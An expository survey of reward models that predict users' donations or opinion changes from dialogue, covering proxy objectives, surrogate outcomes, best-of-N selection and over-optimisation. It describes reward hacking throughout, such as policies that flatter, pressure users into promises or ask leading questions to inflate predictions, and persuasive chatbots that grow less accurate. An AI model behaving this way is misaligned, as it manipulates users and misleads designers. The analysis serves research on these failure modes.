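# Reward models that predict a user's decision from a dialogue: proxy objectives, summed predictions and validation

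## What these models predict and how the prediction becomes a reward

A reward model scores an AI system's output, and developers use the scores to steer the system towards higher-scoring output. In most chatbots the score represents the quality of a reply, but some dialogue systems use a reward model that predicts a user's decision. It takes the text of a conversation and estimates how much the user will donate, whether the user will buy, or how far the user's opinion will move. This estimate is used as the reward. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) classes such predictions as conversational forecasting, which means predicting from an unfinished conversation whether a specified event will follow, such as successful persuasion, a team's decision or a slide into abuse.

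### A donation task

Much of the work on donations uses one dataset of conversations, PersuasionForGood. Wang, Shi and colleagues collected it for *Persuasion for Good* (2019) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. In each conversation, one worker, the persuader, asks another, the persuadee, to donate part of their pay for the task to the charity Save the Children.

Both workers first filled in a survey about their personality, moral values and how they make decisions. Wang and colleagues then assigned the two roles at random. They gave the persuader tips and sample sentences, and told the persuadee only that the conversation would be about a charity. The two workers chatted by text for at least ten turns. After the chat, each privately entered in a text box how much of their task payment to donate, from nothing to all of it. A second survey asked about age,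 income and the conversation.

Over two months, 1,285 participants produced 1,017 dialogues. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) donated and 472 gave nothing. The average donation was $0.35, but Wang and colleagues do not say whether this covers persuadees, persuaders or both. Persuaders could also donate, and 42% did. Donations were small because participants were paid little. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, report a payment of $2 and reduce any larger recorded donation to that amount.

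Because the box is private, the persuadee's stated decision, which they tell the persuader in the chat, can differ from their recorded decision, which is the amount they enter in the box. Some persuadees who had promised money entered less than they promised, or nothing.

### Terms and notation

Let a_t be the system's utterance at turn t and u_t the user's reply. The transcript through turn t is h_t, where h_0 is the situation before anyone has typed and h_T is the finished dialogue. Y is the recorded decision, which in PersuasionForGood is either the amount donated or a binary value, 1 for a donation and 0 for none. In the training data, Y is the transcript's label. An outcome predictor is a model f that takes a full or partial transcript and returns f(h_t), an estimate of Y.

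Developers fit f to pairs of transcripts and labels. If they minimise the squared error, the best possible predictor is the conditional average

f(h_t) = E[Y | h_t],

which is the mean recorded decision over all dialogues that begin with h_t. For a yes-or-no label the same expression is a probability. Suppose that half the persuadees who have said certain things by turn 5 go on to give $0.70 and the other half give nothing. The right prediction is then $0.35, an amount that none of them gives. The average also runs over the ways in which the training dialogues went on after turn 5, so an early prediction depends on how well the persuaders in the data usually finished the job.

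A model that predicts from partial transcripts needs partial transcripts in its training data. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had language models argue for political positions with British adults, who rated their agreement before and after the chat. To train a predictor on 56,283 of these conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues cut each one into its first turn, its first two turns, its first three, and so on, and used each piece as a separate example, according to the paper's supplement. The main target was the persuasive effect at the end of the whole conversation, so all seven examples from a seven-turn chat share the same outcome.

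The rule or model that chooses a_t from the dialogue so far is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy holds many dialogues and receives a number, the reward r_t, after each turn. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to high totals more likely. The total for one dialogue is the return:

G = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T.

Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a constant factor per turn, usually a little below 1.

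The last symbol, U, is the true objective, which is what the designer wants the system to achieve. A charity might want money from donors who heard only true statements and do not regret the gift. The recorded decision Y captures at most part of that. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-part objective for a courtroom game in which one language model argues for conviction and another plays a juror. The first model should shift the juror's belief as far as possible while keeping a separate score for honest and uncoercive argument above a minimum. Few systems have a usable measure of U, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Developers who use an outcome predictor make two substitutions, first Y for U and then f for Y.

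### Three uses of a predictor

A predictor can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Zeng, Legaspi and colleagues (2024) trained a fundraising policy this way in *Counterfactual Reasoning Using Predicted Latent Personality Dimensions for Optimizing Persuasion Outcome*. A neural network fitted to PersuasionForGood donations estimates how much a finished dialogue would raise, and the policy learns to choose lines that lead to higher estimates.

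The same kind of model can work as a filter, with no change to the language model that writes the replies. The system drafts N candidates, the predictor scores the conversation as it would stand after each, and the user receives only the winner:

a_t = the candidate a with the highest f(h_{t−1} followed by a).

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, call this best-of-N sample rejection and ran it on the app of Chai Research, where people chat with invented friends, mentors and characters. Hackenburg and colleagues drew 12 candidates at each turn in one study and 20 in the next. The model that generates the candidates and the filter together form a new policy, and selection pushes that policy towards high predictions much as training would. *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of crisis counselling, uses the same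 calculation to measure how pivotal a moment is. A program generates several likely next responses, a forecasting model estimates the outcome after each, and the moment counts as pivotal if the estimates differ widely.

Developers also use predictors to compare finished systems. The predictor scores a set of dialogues from each system, and the system with the higher average score is judged better. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use their model, P[Love], both for this comparison, which they call offline evaluation, and as a training reward. P[Love] estimates the probability that a user of the Meta AI chatbot will put a heart emoji on a reply. To compare candidate chatbots, they average its scores over a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. Zeng and colleagues also used their donation predictor for both purposes, so an error in it could affect both the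 training and the measurement of the result.

Judging whether a user has agreed is different from predicting what the user will do. In *DialogXpert* (2025), a language model reads the conversation so far and has to determine whether the persuader has convinced the persuadee to donate, so it judges the decision the persuadee has stated. An outcome predictor for the same task has to estimate what donation the persuadee will enter after the persuader has left.

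### Why developers want a prediction

Some outcomes are rare, and others take weeks to observe. Han and colleagues report that users put a heart on about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, so a thousand replies yield roughly one positive example. App companies also care about retention, the share of users who still come back some days after their first chat, which is commonly measured at day thirty. Irvine and colleagues point out that to measure this, a company has to keep the same chatbot running for the same group of users for all thirty days.

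Reinforcement learning also needs far more dialogues than most experimenters can pay for. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade a simulated user (another language model in the user's role). They ran 1,800 scenarios twice, with four dialogues per scenario each time, for a total of 14,400 dialogues. Human pairs would have needed more than two years to produce that many at the pace at which the PersuasionForGood dialogues were collected. Zeng and colleagues cite the expense and limited coverage of such annotated data as a reason to generate dialogues with a program.

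More money would not entirely remove the need for predictions. When a filter picks one reply out of 12, the other 11 never reach the user, so they have no outcome. A simulated persuadee has no pay to donate, so a dialogue with one has no recorded decision, only a predicted donation. However, Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention, and signals that depend little on any particular reply, can be much more difficult to model.

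### One reward at the end or one at every turn

The simplest scheme pays nothing until the dialogue is over:

r_t = 0 for t < T, and r_T = f(h_T).

The return is then f(h_T), one predicted donation per dialogue, in dollars like Y. Zeng and colleagues used this form in 2024. The courtroom game of Wei and colleagues also computes its reward at the end, but from a simulated juror rather than a predictor fitted to real decisions. The juror model produces a probability of conviction after each of three rounds, and the reward is the last probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for output in the right format.

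A single reward at the end of a dialogue gives little information about which utterances earned it. Liu and colleagues object that the policy cannot learn from a final yes or no whether it succeeded by diagnosing the user's worries well or by chance. Many developers therefore give a reward after every turn. The 2026 system by Zeng and colleagues does this with three predictors, which estimate the user's agreement, the donation and any change of mind. The reward adds the agreement and donation estimates, each weighted at 0.4, and subtracts the change-of-mind estimate, weighted at 0.2.

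Rewarding every turn changes what the return measures. Under the end-only scheme, a three-turn dialogue with predicted donations of $0.20, $0.30 and $0.50 has a return of $0.50. If each turn's prediction is a reward, the return is $1.00, although the user will make at most one donation. Three more turns at $0.50 each would raise the return to $2.50, even though the predicted donation would still be $0.50.

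Rewarding the change in the prediction avoids this. With r_t = f(h_t) − f(h_{t−1}), every intermediate term cancels in the sum and the return is f(h_T) − f(h_0), however long the dialogue runs. If the prediction before the first turn was $0.15, the return in the example is $0.35. Liu and colleagues use this pattern for their per-turn reward. After each reply, they put three yes-or-no questions to the simulated user in a side copy of the conversation, including whether it is now more open to the proposal. They subtract the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes" and average over the three questions. The reward is half the change in this average since the previous turn. They argue that rewarding the level would credit the persuader for receptiveness it did not create. They also add a reward at the end, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, because a policy could otherwise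 keep making the user feel better without ever asking for a decision.

A model can predict the user's decision at every turn without each prediction becoming a reward. Hackenburg and colleagues use their predictor's score at each turn only to rank candidate replies, and do not sum the scores. *SalesRLAgent* (Nandakishor M, 2025) describes a commercial system that updates a probability of purchase throughout a sales conversation and offers it to salespeople as guidance.

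### How a decision predictor differs from a preference model

The usual reward model for a chatbot is a preference model. Annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers fit a score g to the choices, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B))).

Han and colleagues use both kinds of model. They trained their helpfulness model on pairwise choices by expert annotators, and P[Love] on a million replies labelled by whether the user left a heart. They wanted the second model because annotators who follow written guidelines may not share users' priorities. Irvine and colleagues took their labels from user behaviour for a more practical reason, which is that contractors must rank tens of thousands of replies per system and find it hard to rank them by how engaging they are. Under one of their rules, a reply counts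 as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it.

The scores also differ in whether they can be checked individually. Only the difference g(A) − g(B) enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and no single score is right or wrong. A prediction of $0.35 means that similar dialogues should bring in 35 cents on average, which anyone with the donation records can check. Developers' choice of training data can stop predictions from matching real averages. Han and colleagues raised the share of replies with a heart from about 0.1% to 10% for training, so the raw output of P[Love] should be far above the real frequency unless someone corrects it, though it can still rank replies correctly.

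Unlike preference models, P[Love] and the Chai models predict something the user does, but that action is small and follows a single reply. A donation comes at the end of a whole conversation and depends on much that the conversation may never mention. Wang and colleagues found from their surveys that older persuadees and those with more agreeable personalities were more likely to give. Two persuadees can type the same words and enter different donation amounts, but a predictor that has only the transcript must return the same number for both.

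## Theory: why a predicted decision is not the objective

A designer who maximises predicted outcomes relies on four assumptions: a higher prediction means that more users agree, users who agree do what they said, the effect lasts, and the effect is good for them. Each assumption may hold in the recorded dialogues but fail once a policy is optimised to raise predictions.

### From a promise to the user's interest

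The prediction itself can be wrong. A persuadee who chats warmly for six turns may get a high score and then decline the request.

In PersuasionForGood, people who agreed to donate during the dialogue often gave less than they had promised, or nothing. Annotators recorded whether the persuadee agreed to donate, and what amount they mentioned, in 300 of the dialogues. In 236 of them the persuadee agreed. Of these people, 88 then entered nothing in the private box, 22 entered less than they had promised and 7 entered more. Wang and colleagues report the first two figures as 43% and 11%, but 88 is 37% of 236 and 22 is 9%. The reported percentages fit a base of about 205, possibly because Wang and colleagues dropped repeat participants from their analysis of donations, which left 252 of the 300 persuadees.

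A reward for agreement would count all 236 dialogues as successes, although in 88 of them the persuadee donated nothing. A predictor fitted to recorded donations does better, because it can learn how often a given kind of promise leads to a payment. But it learns that rate from promises made to human persuaders. If a policy wears people down until they agree, more of them may break their promise in private, and the learned rate will then be too high.

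The recorded decision may not last either. A donation to Save the Children is a single payment, but opinions can drift back. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. A predictor trained on ratings given straight after the chat therefore predicts a shift that has mostly gone a month later. It also cannot distinguish a policy with lasting effects from one whose effects fade, if both produce the same immediate shift.

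Even a lasting change can be bad for the user. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from their chatbots and found that the prompts and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A user who changes their mind because of a false claim counts as a success in Y but a failure in U. Predicting Y better would not fix this, so the designer needs a separate measure of honesty, like the one in Wei and colleagues' courtroom game.

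### Predicting a decision and causing it

An outcome predictor can be very accurate by identifying who was going to donate anyway. Suppose that half of users are keen and half are reluctant, and that 90% of the keen users and 10% of the reluctant users donate regardless of what the system writes. The users' wording in the first few turns reveals which group they belong to.

A predictor fitted to these chats will return 0.9 for keen wording and 0.1 for reluctant wording. If its predictions are rounded to yes or no, they are right 90% of the time. It is also perfectly calibrated and has an R² of 0.64, since the predictions have a variance of 0.16 and the outcomes a variance of 0.25. But training a policy on it doesn't increase donations, because every line the policy could write leads to the same mixture of keen and reluctant users. The average prediction and the share who donate both stay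 at 0.50.

The problem is worse if the system can change what users type without changing what they do. For example, a leading question that no persuader in the training data ever asked might get half of the reluctant users to reply in keen wording. The predictor would then return 0.9 for three quarters of the users and 0.1 for the rest, an average of 0.70, while the share who donate would still be 0.50. The policy would learn to ask the question because doing so raises its reward by 40%.

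PersuasionForGood may contain an example of a strategy that predicts donating without causing it. Wang and colleagues tested whether each of ten persuasion strategies was associated with donating. The only statistically significant association was for donation information, which means telling the persuadee how the donation works, for example that it comes out of the task payment. They suggest that clear instructions make it easier to give, or that persuadees who already want to donate ask about the procedure and the persuader answers. Randomly assigning roles prevented persuaders from picking their partners, but it does not settle which explanation is right, because persuaders still chose what to write after reading their partners' replies.

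The alternative explanation could produce a large difference on its own. In the example above, suppose 60% of keen users and 10% of reluctant users ask how to donate, and the persuader tells only those who ask. Then 79% of users who are told how to donate do so, compared with 35% of those who are not told. A predictor that used only the persuader's side of the chat would value telling users how to donate at 44 percentage points, although its effect is zero.

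Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, separate two averages that are easy to mix up:

E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among people who happened to read text x,

E[Y(x)], the average outcome if everyone read text x.

A predictor learns the average outcome among people who happened to read a text, but training a policy requires the average outcome if people were given that text. The two are equal if chance alone decides who reads what, so Lin and colleagues train a language model on data from experiments that assigned texts to readers at random. They weight each outcome by the probability that the new model would write the text divided by the probability that the experiment would show it. An extended version adds an outcome predictor to reduce noise and uses the randomised data to correct the predictor's errors.

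They tested this on short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong, where readers had rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support the protesters. To simulate severely misleading data, they reversed the sign of every outcome used to train the predictor. The language model that relied on the predictor alone became significantly worse, while the model with the correction did not. Reversing every outcome is much harsher than anything a fundraiser is likely to face, and GPT-4 judged the results in place of people. Still, the experiment shows that some randomised data can protect a policy from a bad predictor.

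Random assignment is harder in a conversation, because each reply depends on what the user has typed. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised whole chats, giving the chatbot one of eight persuasion strategies in its instructions. Telling it to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 percentage points, against 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. That difference is an effect of the instruction, but the replies within each chat still depended on the user, so a predictor trained on such chats can score a reply as if it had caused the user's willingness when it only reflected it.

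Companies have far more unrandomised data than randomised data. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues propose training reward models on feedback that users leave during normal use of a product, because controlled annotation is expensive. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* lists differences between users as one possible confounder for reward models trained on observational data.

### When a surrogate can stand in for the outcome

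Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A trial that waits for deaths can take many years, so they often measure a surrogate outcome, such as tumour size, instead of survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when this is legitimate. As *Informed decision‐making* recounts, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and capture all of the treatment's effect on it, so that once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received does not help predict the outcome.

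Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extend the idea to several short-term measures at once. They combine two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures S, but ends before the outcome Y arrives. The other records S and Y but not the treatment. From the second they estimate the surrogate index,

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

where X stands for what is known about each person beforehand. They then compare the average index between the treatment groups of the experiment. An outcome predictor for finished dialogues has the same form: the transcript takes the place of S, and the treatment is the choice of policy. The difference in average index equals the true effect on Y if three conditions hold:

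- Unconfoundedness: among people with the same X, who gets which policy has nothing to do with how they would respond. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: given S and X, the policy tells us nothing more about Y.
- Comparability: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets, and every kind of S that occurs in the experiment also occurs in the data used to fit the index.

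Surrogacy can fail in two ways. The treatment may affect the outcome by a route that S misses, or a hidden trait may affect both S and Y. The second seems fatal for dialogues, since keenness shapes both what people type and what they give. It is fatal for a summary such as "the user agreed". A complete transcript can escape the problem, though, as a short calculation shows. Let k be the hidden trait and π(a_t | h_{t−1}) the probability that the policy writes a_t. The probability of a whole transcript is then the product over all turns of

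π(a_t | h_{t−1}) × P(u_t | h_{t−1}, a_t, k).

Only the second factor contains k, so the policy's factors cancel when we infer the kind of user from the transcript. The same transcript is then equally good evidence of keenness whichever policy was used. If users come from the same population and the policy acts only through the text, E[Y | h_T] is the same function for every policy.

This result applies to the exact average, which nobody has. With 1,017 dialogues, no two alike, a predictor has to generalise from features that many dialogues share, such as friendly wording or a question about payment. Each feature is a summary, and the hidden trait can make predictions based on it wrong. A new policy may also write things that no human persuader wrote, such as the leading question in the earlier example, and this breaks the second half of comparability. For unfinished dialogues, even the exact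 average depends on how the persuaders in the training data usually finished them.

In an advertising example from Athey and colleagues, clicks serve as a surrogate for sales because, in past data, people who clicked on an informative advertisement were more likely to buy the product. Clicks then overpredict sales for a clickbait advertisement, which attracts many clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, should reduce this error. For a fundraising chatbot, a user's "yes, I'll donate" corresponds to the click, and the actual donation corresponds to the sale.

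The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on nine years of results from a job training programme in California. Employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the long-term effect on employment, with a standard error 35% smaller than the direct estimate's. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar success with customer revenue. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the existing policy.

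However, researchers cannot test the two-dataset design's assumptions with those two datasets alone. Checking surrogacy requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome for the same people, which Athey and colleagues had for the job programme. Hidden traits tend to make surrogate estimates too high, according to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024). *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the index for such cases. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Companies with many past experiments can instead check whether a proxy and the real outcome usually moved together.

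### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also improve a surrogate but worsen the outcome, even when a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome. This is called the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are dangerous disturbances of the heartbeat. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced arrhythmias, and patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease. Later trials found that the drug was associated with a significantly higher risk of cardiac death.

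The same can happen with promises. Suppose that only users who promise to donate do so. A polite chatbot gets promises from 50% of users, and 80% of those users keep them, so 40% of all users donate. A pushier chatbot gets promises from 70%, but only half of those users keep them, so 35% donate. Promising predicts donating under both chatbots, yet the pushier one gets more promises and fewer donations. A predictor fitted to the polite chatbot's dialogues would probably score the pushier chatbot higher.

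Conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox for the average user can still allow it for particular people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) points out that earlier criteria use population measures, either the average effect or the change in the whole distribution of outcomes. Suppose a new policy makes all of 100 users sound more receptive. Fifteen people donate who otherwise wouldn't have, and five who would have donated are annoyed and don't. The surrogate and the outcome both improve on average, but for those five the surrogate improves while the outcome gets worse. Nobody can identify them from the data, because each user talked to only one policy. This matters little to a charity that counts only its income, but more to a designer whose true objective includes how each user fares.

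### Selecting replies with a noisy predictor

When the predictor does carry some information about cause and effect, how much does selection gain? Take best-of-N selection at a single turn, where the system sends the top-scored of N candidate replies. Let Z be the predictor's score for a candidate and Q the average outcome that would follow if the system sent it. Measure both as distances from their averages over possible candidates, in standard deviations. If Z and Q are jointly normal with correlation r, then

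E[Q | Z = z] = r z.

Write e_N for the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws. The expected gain over a randomly chosen candidate is then

r × e_N standard deviations of Q.

Hackenburg and colleagues used two numbers of candidates. For the smaller, N = 12, e_N is about 1.63. With a perfect predictor, the gain would be about 1.63 standard deviations. With an illustrative r of 0.39, at which the scores account for about 15% of the variation in Q, it would be about 0.64.

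Drafting more candidates soon adds little. With 20 candidates, the maximum is 1.87 and the gain at r = 0.39 is 0.73. Raising r to 0.5 with only 12 candidates would give a gain of 0.81. Reaching that gain at r = 0.39 would take more than 30 candidates.

The gain in points or dollars also depends on how much the candidates really differ. If a model writes 12 very similar replies, even a perfect predictor can gain little by choosing among them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that selection added 2.32 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models they had trained for conversation themselves, but only 0.63 points on average to that of commercial models. They suggest this may be because commercial models write more uniform replies.

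The winner's score also tends to overstate how good the winner is, because the highest score usually includes some positive error. If each score is the true value plus independent error, an r of 0.39 means that the scores have a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the true values. Measured in standard deviations of the true values, the best of 12 scores is about 4.2 above average, but the chosen reply is only 0.64 above average. A predictor that is calibrated among the candidates avoids this, because its scores are already shrunk towards the average.

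The r in the formula is the correlation across candidate replies to the same user. Developers usually measure accuracy across dialogues with many users, which can give a very different number. In the example with keen and reluctant users, the correlation between prediction and donation is 0.8 across users but zero across replies to the same user. Using 0.8 in the formula gives a gain of 1.3 standard deviations from 12 candidates, but the actual gain is zero.

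Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured a gap of this kind. GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg compared the scores with reference ratings of quality. The correlation was 0.47 over all replies but 0.27 among replies to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better answers than others. Picking the top-scored reply captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought.

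Under the normal formula, the captured share equals r, because a perfect selector gains e_N and an imperfect one gains r × e_N. The within-prompt r of 0.27 therefore implies a share of 27%, much closer to the actual 21% than the 47% implied by the overall r. Ties may explain part of the remaining gap, since GPT-5 gave both replies the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When Landesberg instead asked GPT-5 to compare two replies directly, the captured share on a set of pairs rose from 21% to 61%.

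Landesberg could rate all four replies to a prompt, but replies that a filter rejects have no outcome. To estimate r among candidates, a developer has to send some users a randomly chosen candidate instead of the top-scored one and check whether higher-scored replies lead to more donations.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimised reward models

According to the normal formula, more selection never hurts, since r × e_N keeps growing with N. Reward models often do worse than this. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

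*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A model answers a prompt with reply A 49% of the time, reply B 49% of the time and reply C 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that C has in abundance, and its scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. In the model's ordinary output the reward looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.88 with quality, because C hardly ever appears. But C has the highest score, so best-of-N selection will send C whenever it turns up. The averages work out as follows:

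| Candidates (N) | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at four candidates and is lower with 20 than with no selection. A test on ordinary output would contain few examples of C and could easily miss the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented this pattern for language models in 2023. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every step, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences. They measured optimisation by how far the new policy's replies had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of K and then fell.

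Their work left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. They treat the possible replies as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the training data as M comparisons between pairs of replies. They prove that the expected gain in true reward cannot exceed

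σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Beyond that point the data do not contain enough information to say which replies are better, and further optimisation mostly exploits the proxy's errors. For best-of-N selection, K is conventionally log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.57 for 12 candidates. The bound is then 1.77σ, slightly above the 1.63σ that a perfect selector would gain.

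Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and selected among up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the best gold reward it could reach grew with √(log M), with an R² of 0.992. Log M fitted almost as well (0.990) and a straight line in M much worse (0.571), so the exact curve is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only 40%.

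We can't use this law to calculate a safe number of candidates for a donation predictor, because the law concerns comparisons between replies, while a recorded donation is a single noisy label for a whole conversation. Still, a predictor fitted to about a thousand donations probably supports only mild optimisation.

Researchers disagree about whether decline is inevitable. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an initial improvement followed by a decline as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among replies. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that an imperfect reward does not by itself force any one curve. If a reward model's only error is to add the same constant to every score, it still ranks replies perfectly, and selecting with it does no harm. Other errors can lead to steady improvement, immediate decline, or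 a decline followed by a recovery. The second view seems right in general, because the normal formula describes an imperfect predictor with no decline. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour replies that the policy can learn to produce. For example, a donation predictor that is 10 cents too high only for users who have just heard flattery will teach the policy to flatter.

Developers can retrain the reward model on new human feedback as the policy changes. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

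They can also watch for the problem during training. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. A value near 1 is healthy, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning. This measure has weaknesses for dialogues. The correlation can stay high because users differ, as in Landesberg's data, or fall merely because the policy now produces dialogues with similar scores. It also does not change if every prediction becomes too high by the same amount. A second measure in *Better Call Reward* detects this last problem by comparing how far the average proxy reward and the average true reward have risen since training began. Both measures need a steady supply of true rewards, so a fundraising system would have to keep running some chats with people who can donate while its policy is still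 changing.

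## Theory: what adding up predictions does to their errors

Developers often add predictions together, and they use "cumulative reward" for two different sums. The 2026 system by Zeng and colleagues adds the rewards for successive turns of one dialogue. *Generative Framework for Personalized Persuasion* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds predictions across dialogues. Its system gives no reward until the last turn, so each dialogue has a single predicted donation, and the paper plots the running total of these donations over a list of dialogues.

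A total over dialogues adds up predicted donations from different people, so it is an amount of money that a charity might receive, whereas a total over the turns of one dialogue adds up repeated forecasts of the same donation.

### One decision counted many times

If every turn's prediction is a reward, extra turns raise the return, and this can outweigh differences in users' willingness to donate. Suppose one user has a 0.6 chance of donating at each of 5 turns, and another has a 0.3 chance at each of 12 turns. The sums are 3.0 and 3.6, so the policy learns to prefer the second dialogue, although the first user is twice as likely to donate.

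If the scores can be negative, adding them up rewards the policy for ending the chat early. A predictor of opinion change might return −0.1 at every turn for a user who is drifting away from the system's position. Each further turn would lower the policy's total reward by 0.1, even if the user might still be persuaded.

Limiting the length of dialogues reduces the problem. Zeng and colleagues stop their simulated dialogues at ten turns. Their discount factor, the constant by which the algorithm shrinks later rewards, has little effect over so few turns. At 0.99 per turn, a reward nine turns away still keeps 91% of its value. A longer dialogue therefore usually gets a higher total reward, up to the ten-turn limit.

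Making every dialogue the same length would not fully solve the problem either, because the sum also depends on when the predictions are high. In a ten-turn dialogue, one policy might excite the user at once, so that the prediction stays at 0.6 for nine turns and then drops to 0.4. Another might hold the prediction at 0.2 for eight turns and raise it to 0.7 for the last two. The first policy receives a total reward of 5.8 and the second 3.0, although the second ends with the more willing user.

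### How the error of a sum grows

Let p_t be the correct prediction after turn t, and let e_t = f(h_t) − p_t be the predictor's error. Suppose that the error has mean b and standard deviation σ at every turn, and that the errors at any two turns of the same dialogue have correlation ρ. The mean error of the sum is Tb. The variance of the sum consists of T variances and the covariances of T(T−1) ordered pairs of turns:

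Tσ² + T(T−1)ρσ² = Tσ²[1 + (T−1)ρ].

With T = 10 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the summed error is 0.32 if the errors are independent. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.91, close to the 1.0 it would be if the predictor made the same error at every turn.

High correlations between the errors are more likely than low ones, because each transcript contains all of the previous one. If the predictor misreads a joke at turn 3 as a promise, it may make the same mistake at turn 10, because the joke is still in the transcript. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) also expect highly correlated errors in consecutive predictions from a network that carries a memory from one step to the next.

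Adding up repeated predictions can still help to compare dialogues of equal length. Suppose the correct predictions for two ten-turn dialogues differ by 0.1 at every turn, and each prediction's error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The correct sums then differ by 1.0. This is about three times the standard deviation of each sum if the errors are independent, but only 1.1 times if their correlation is ρ = 0.8, so at that correlation ten predictions contain little more information than one.

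Developers could remove the reward for length by dividing the sum by T. But at ρ = 0.8, the average of ten predictions has a standard deviation of 0.09, only slightly below the 0.10 of a single prediction. The excitable policy also still gets a higher average than the patient one.

The bias matters most when the policy can influence it. Suppose a compliment raises every later prediction by 10 cents but does not affect the donation. If the reward is only the last prediction, the compliment adds 10 cents to it. If the reward is the sum of all predictions in a ten-turn dialogue, a compliment in the first turn adds $1.00, while a request in the last turn that raises the actual donation by $0.50 adds only $0.50.

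### Rewarding the last prediction or the change

Rewarding only the last prediction keeps the error at b and σ, however long the dialogue is. But many reinforcement learning methods assign credit for a late reward to earlier utterances by passing value estimates back one step at a time. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates such methods need to correct a bias in those estimates grows exponentially with the reward's delay.

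Discounting an end-only reward also brings back a length preference, this time for short dialogues. The 2025 system by Zeng and colleagues uses a discount factor of 0.9. If discounting starts from the first turn, a predicted donation of $0.50 after 12 turns is worth about the same as one of $0.24 after 5. This preference may suit a developer who wants short chats, but it doesn't reflect how much the user gives.

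If developers reward the change in the prediction instead, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave a return of f(h_T) − f(h_0). If every dialogue starts from the same situation, f(h_0) is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under an undiscounted end-only reward. The policy now gets feedback at every turn, and the error in that feedback has a useful property. A constant bias cancels, and the variance of the error in one change is

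2σ²(1 − ρ).

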